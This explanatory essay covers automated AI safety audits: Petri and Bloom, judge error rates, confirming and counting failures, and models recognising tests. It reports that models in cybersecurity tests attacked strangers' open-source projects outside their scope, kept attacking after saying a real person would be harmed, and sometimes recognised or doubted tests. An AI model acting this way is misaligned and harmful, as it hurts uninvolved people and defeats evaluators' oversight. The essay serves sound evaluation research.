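The trained auditor scored 99.6 on avoiding false discoveries. It also increasingly ran controlled experiments, varying the wording and scenario to see what affected the target's response, while the auditors with faulty rewards tended to pressure the target into a confession. Its skill carried over to the AuditBench models, whose hidden behaviours came from training rather than a prompt.

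These results show that training can improve a search model, but not whether training on search histories would teach it to use a growing record. Finding out would require comparing the model's tenth test on a new target with and without the first nine in its context.

### Petri and Bloom today

The current version of Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scales for judging conversations, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. An audit lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge then reads the whole transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on each scale, and cites the messages that support each score. Some scales measure the target's behaviour, such as unprompted sycophancy. Others measure the audit itself, including whether the auditor got stuck in a loop or failed to carry out the scenario. Users should check the scores for the audit before trusting the other scores.

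Petri runs audits in parallel, one for each seed, so an auditor normally cannot use what another has found. Users can give the auditor skills that contain background knowledge or advice on method, in the same folder format that other agents use. In separate work, Anthropic gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code that people had collected by hand. An auditor modelled on Voyager would instead write and save its own procedures after successful audits.

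For now, people do much of the learning between audits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its developers draft a seed, try it on several models, read the transcripts and revise the seed if the auditor did something unexpected. This is the same loop as in Reflexion, except that a person writes the lesson. The seed library grew from 111 to 181 entries in that version.

Many of these revisions were meant to make the tests harder to recognise. A model that suspects a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a search can miss failures that users would encounter. Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to revise before the target receives them. On Claude models, the rate at which targets showed awareness of the test fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both.

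The developers could measure a model's awareness only when the model stated it. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunity now came later in the conversation, among mundane details, and they overlooked it. A lower score after such a change is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which can make tests more realistic by running them with the system prompt and harness that the model has in real use. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

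Bloom, a companion tool that now runs on Petri, studies one behaviour in depth. The user chooses one of 20 built-in behaviours or describes a new one. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes how one model generates varied scenarios, an auditor plays them out with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the chosen behaviour. Bloom writes the scenarios before the conversations begin, so the target's responses do not influence which tests come next. This makes Bloom less suited to discovering an unexpected failure, but useful for following one up. If a Petri audit finds an odd case of flattery, for example, a researcher can describe that behaviour to Bloom and test it in many new scenarios. Because the scenarios depend on the description and settings, others can repeat the test only if researchers publish both with the scores.

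## Confirming and counting the failures found

A search produces a list of outputs that a judge has marked as failures. Some will be flukes, some will be duplicates, and some will be the judge's mistakes. Researchers need further tests to tell these apart, and a different kind of test to learn how often the target fails in ordinary use.

### From one bad answer to a confirmed failure

Suppose the calendar search produces a story about a shopkeeper who needs to know the weekday of 1 March 1900, and the target answers Friday instead of Thursday. The researcher first reruns the exact question, say 20 times, each in a fresh context. The original run doesn't count, because the search selected it for failing. If the target fails three of the 20 runs, its failure rate on this question is probably between 3% and 38%.

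The researcher then shortens the test, removing first the shopkeeper and then the other details, and keeps each cut if the failure still occurs. Every version needs many runs, because a failure that occurs 15% of the time will be absent from a single run 85% of the time, even if the cut had no effect on it.

The researcher then changes one condition at a time. The year 2000 was a leap year, but 1800 and 1900 were not. If the target also gets 1 March 1800 wrong but gets 1 March 2000 and 28 February 1900 right, it is probably misapplying the leap-year rule for century years. If it fails only when the date appears in a story, the cause is something other than the leap-year rule.

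The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a change of this kind when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where the model sometimes attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). AISI added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour in these scenarios, but not all of it.

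Researchers also have to merge duplicates, since forty wrong answers about century years count as one failure. A sensible rule is to merge two cases if the same change fixes both. Models can help, but they don't always agree. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), three models judged whether defects reported in a benchmark had the same cause as defects that experts had described. Any two models agreed on 79% to 88% of 247 pairs, and the three found exact matches for 20, 19 and 17 of the 24 known defects. A count of distinct failures depends partly on who does the merging, so researchers should publish the groups along with the total.

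### Replaying a real incident

During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. Its task was to break into a simulated network, but it had internet access and tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs.

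Mythos 5 had called the project's maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise had included a fictional programmer. It may have lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, or had the evidence and attacked anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access.

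When the context fills up during a long run, the harness replaces the earlier record with a summary, which then serves as the model's memory. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

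| Summary | What Mythos 5 did | What it answered when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about four clarifications | Continued the attack | Often denied that a real person would be harmed |
| More than about four | Continued at the same rate | Mostly said that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope |
| All 16 | Continued in every run | Said the same more often |
| All 16 and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 runs | Not reported |

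Missing information cannot explain this pattern, because the model gave the right answer from the same summary it had when it attacked. The last row is less precise. With 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The gap between models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question they are asked. Six of seven models often attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed, but only three showed a clear gap when Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5 both simulated the environment and classified the results, so a single misreading could affect the simulation and the classification.

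The replays do not show how much the model's own notes contributed to the attack. The original summary contained misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced in every version. Replaying the unedited summary as well would have measured the effect of those words. All the replays also began with an attack already under way, so they show how persistent the behaviour was, but not how often a new run would reach that point.

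To check whether the failure was limited to this transcript, the researchers ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs.

### When most reports are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly wrong reports if failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 tests show a real failure. The judge catches 90% of these, or 45, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199. Only 45 of its 244 reports, or 18%, are right.

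The judge's report also exaggerates the failure rate, at 2.4% instead of 0.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula from medical screening. If $r$ is the share of tests the judge flags, $s$ the share of real failures it catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the true failure rate is

$$\frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0244-0.02}{0.9-0.02} = 0.005$$

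which gives back the 50 real failures. In practice, researchers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample that people have labelled, and a small error in $f$ changes the answer a great deal. If people label 500 harmless outputs and the judge has flagged ten, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. At 1%, the formula gives 162 failures. At anything above 2.44%, it gives fewer than none.

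When failures are this rare, it is better for people to read all 244 reports. They would find the 45 real failures, but not the five that the judge missed. Those five are among the 9,756 unflagged outputs, and a random sample of 300 of these would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one.

### Searches that learn the judge's mistakes

False alarms do more damage when the search model learns from them. If the harness stores all 244 reports as successful tests, four out of five stored examples will be judge errors, and the search model will write more tests like them.

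The share of reported failures that are real can fall with each round. Suppose a new test modelled on a real failure exposes a failure 30% of the time, while a test modelled on a judge's mistake fools the judge again 90% of the time. The 45 real cases then lead to about 14 new ones, and the 199 false cases to 179. Only 7% of the new reports are correct, and after another round only 2.5% are. The list of reported failures stays long, but the search increasingly finds the judge's weaknesses instead of the target's. Reflexion's programming agent wrote faulty tests that misled it in a similar way.

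Searches for harmful outputs show the same drift. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The outputs came from several search methods, some of which used a judge to choose or improve their attempts. As these searches went on, people did not find the outputs consistently more harmful. In one comparison, the method that generated many variants and kept the one rated most harmful appeared the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

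A second judge can filter the reports before they enter the store. The table shows the results of applying a second judge, with the same error rates as the first, to the 244 reports.

| Judges | Real failures kept | False alarms kept | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge only | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Second judge with independent errors | about 41 | 4 | 91% |
| Second judge that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 41 | about 100 | 29% |

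Nearly all the benefit comes from independence, which different models provide less of than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

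independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The items included many on which people disagree, so the correlation may be lower for clearer questions.

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did even worse as a second opinion. Given outputs that another judge had already flagged, half of them harmful and half not, four specialised judges scored little better than chance. These were older models tested only on flagged outputs, but those are the outputs a second judge has to check. A calendar program, a person or a judge with a reference answer is likely to make different mistakes from the first judge, so any of these is a better choice than another model with a similar prompt.

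### How accurate current judges are

Judges do best when they can compare an output with a reference. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged answers using a summary of the expected unsafe answer to each question, and its verdicts matched one person's in 95 of 100 cases and another's in 96. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges without reference answers were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than problems with financial advice.

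*DailySafe* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations, or 90%. That figure doesn't show how many of the 31 errors were false alarms. A judge can mostly raise false alarms or mostly miss violations. For one judge in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, missed violations outnumbered false alarms by up to twenty to one.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on agents with memory. It missed only two of 177 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, so 61% of the answers it flagged were actually unsafe. About a fifth of all the answers in that sample were unsafe. If there were only 50 failures in 10,000 tests and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the answers it flagged would be unsafe.

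Agreement can also look high simply because most cases are negative. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a human reviewer decided whether agents had checked their work, and the answer was no in 75 of 81 cases. A judge that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

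The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The automatic judge scored 0.29 when compared with people, but two people scored no higher when compared with each other. In such a case, the definition of the failure needs to be improved before anyone can attribute the low score to the judge.

A judge's errors can also differ between target models. Suppose two models each have 50 real failures in 10,000 tests. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless outputs and 3% of the second's, it will report 244 failures for the first and about 344 for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to assume that error rates measured on one model apply to another.

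Reviewers who check a sample should not know the judge's verdicts. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 records, confirmed them all in one step. This procedure favours agreement. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used a better design, giving reviewers only the rubric and the conversation as the target had received it, without the target's name. For each of three judges, they checked four flagged cases, three unflagged and three borderline. Ten cases can expose a badly miscalibrated judge, but they are too few to estimate its error rates.

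### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Confirmed failures still don't show how often a model fails, because the search focuses on situations where failures are likely. Across all the scenarios Souly and colleagues used, 29% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in the most severe behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to misbehaviour in early testing, 52% did. Even the 29% isn't a rate for ordinary use, because the prompt used to generate the scenarios described situations likely to produce the behaviour.

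To estimate a failure rate, researchers need a random sample of the tasks they care about, such as real user requests. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, that chance is about 5%, so finding no failures in 300 tests puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other values of $n$, the upper limit is about $3/n$. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit for 300 tests rises to about 1.1%.

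A failure rate just under 1% still allows almost 10,000 failures in a million requests. A random sample can also miss a failure that a search finds easily. If the true rate is 0.5%, 300 random tests find no failures 22% of the time. The search shows that the failure exists and what triggers it, and the random sample gives an upper bound on how common it is likely to be.

Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, three in each of the 100 new scenarios. Because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, this result doesn't establish that its rate of such attempts is below 1%. If repeated runs always ended alike, the evidence would amount to 100 tests, and the upper limit on the rate would be about 3%. Either limit would apply only to scenarios of this kind.

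The reason for a low count also matters. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but when it stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in scenarios with fewer obstacles.

### How a store narrows the search

Memory makes a search more efficient partly by concentrating it on areas where it has already found failures. Suppose the calendar search finds the century-year failure early and spends 150 of its 200 tests on leap years. The other 16 of the 20 cells then get about three tests each. If the target fails 10% of the time in one of these cells, three tests have only a 27% chance of revealing a failure there. The store would contain dozens of failures even though the search had barely tested four of the five topics.

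The share of cells with enough tests to detect the failure rate that matters is a better measure than the number of cells with at least one test, which would hide this problem. Detecting a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 29 tests in a cell, or 580 for the whole grid. Researchers can also reserve perhaps a fifth of the budget for random tests that the search model writes without its store.

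A grid covers only the kinds of failure that someone listed. A second search that starts with an empty store gives a rough estimate of how many others exist. If the first search finds 20 kinds of failure, the second finds 15 and ten are in both, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. The two searches found 25 different kinds, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number is probably higher, because two similar searches tend to find the same easy failures.

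Coverage also depends on which records are searched. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

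### Targets that recognise a test

A safety test can miss a target model's failures if the model recognises that it is being tested. The test can also exaggerate them if the model believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may then assume that nobody can be harmed.

Both appeared in the 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The statement was true, which makes the model's 32% attack rate hard to interpret. But Souly and colleagues found that it also cited flaws that did not exist. It dismissed one 64-character string as fake, saying the string had 63 characters instead of 64.

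Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models mentioned this much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models are safer or just better at recognising the test. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, even Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse its actions, because it can believe the same thing in real use. Mythos 5 did in the original incident, and OpenAI has reported that models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence of a failure even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.
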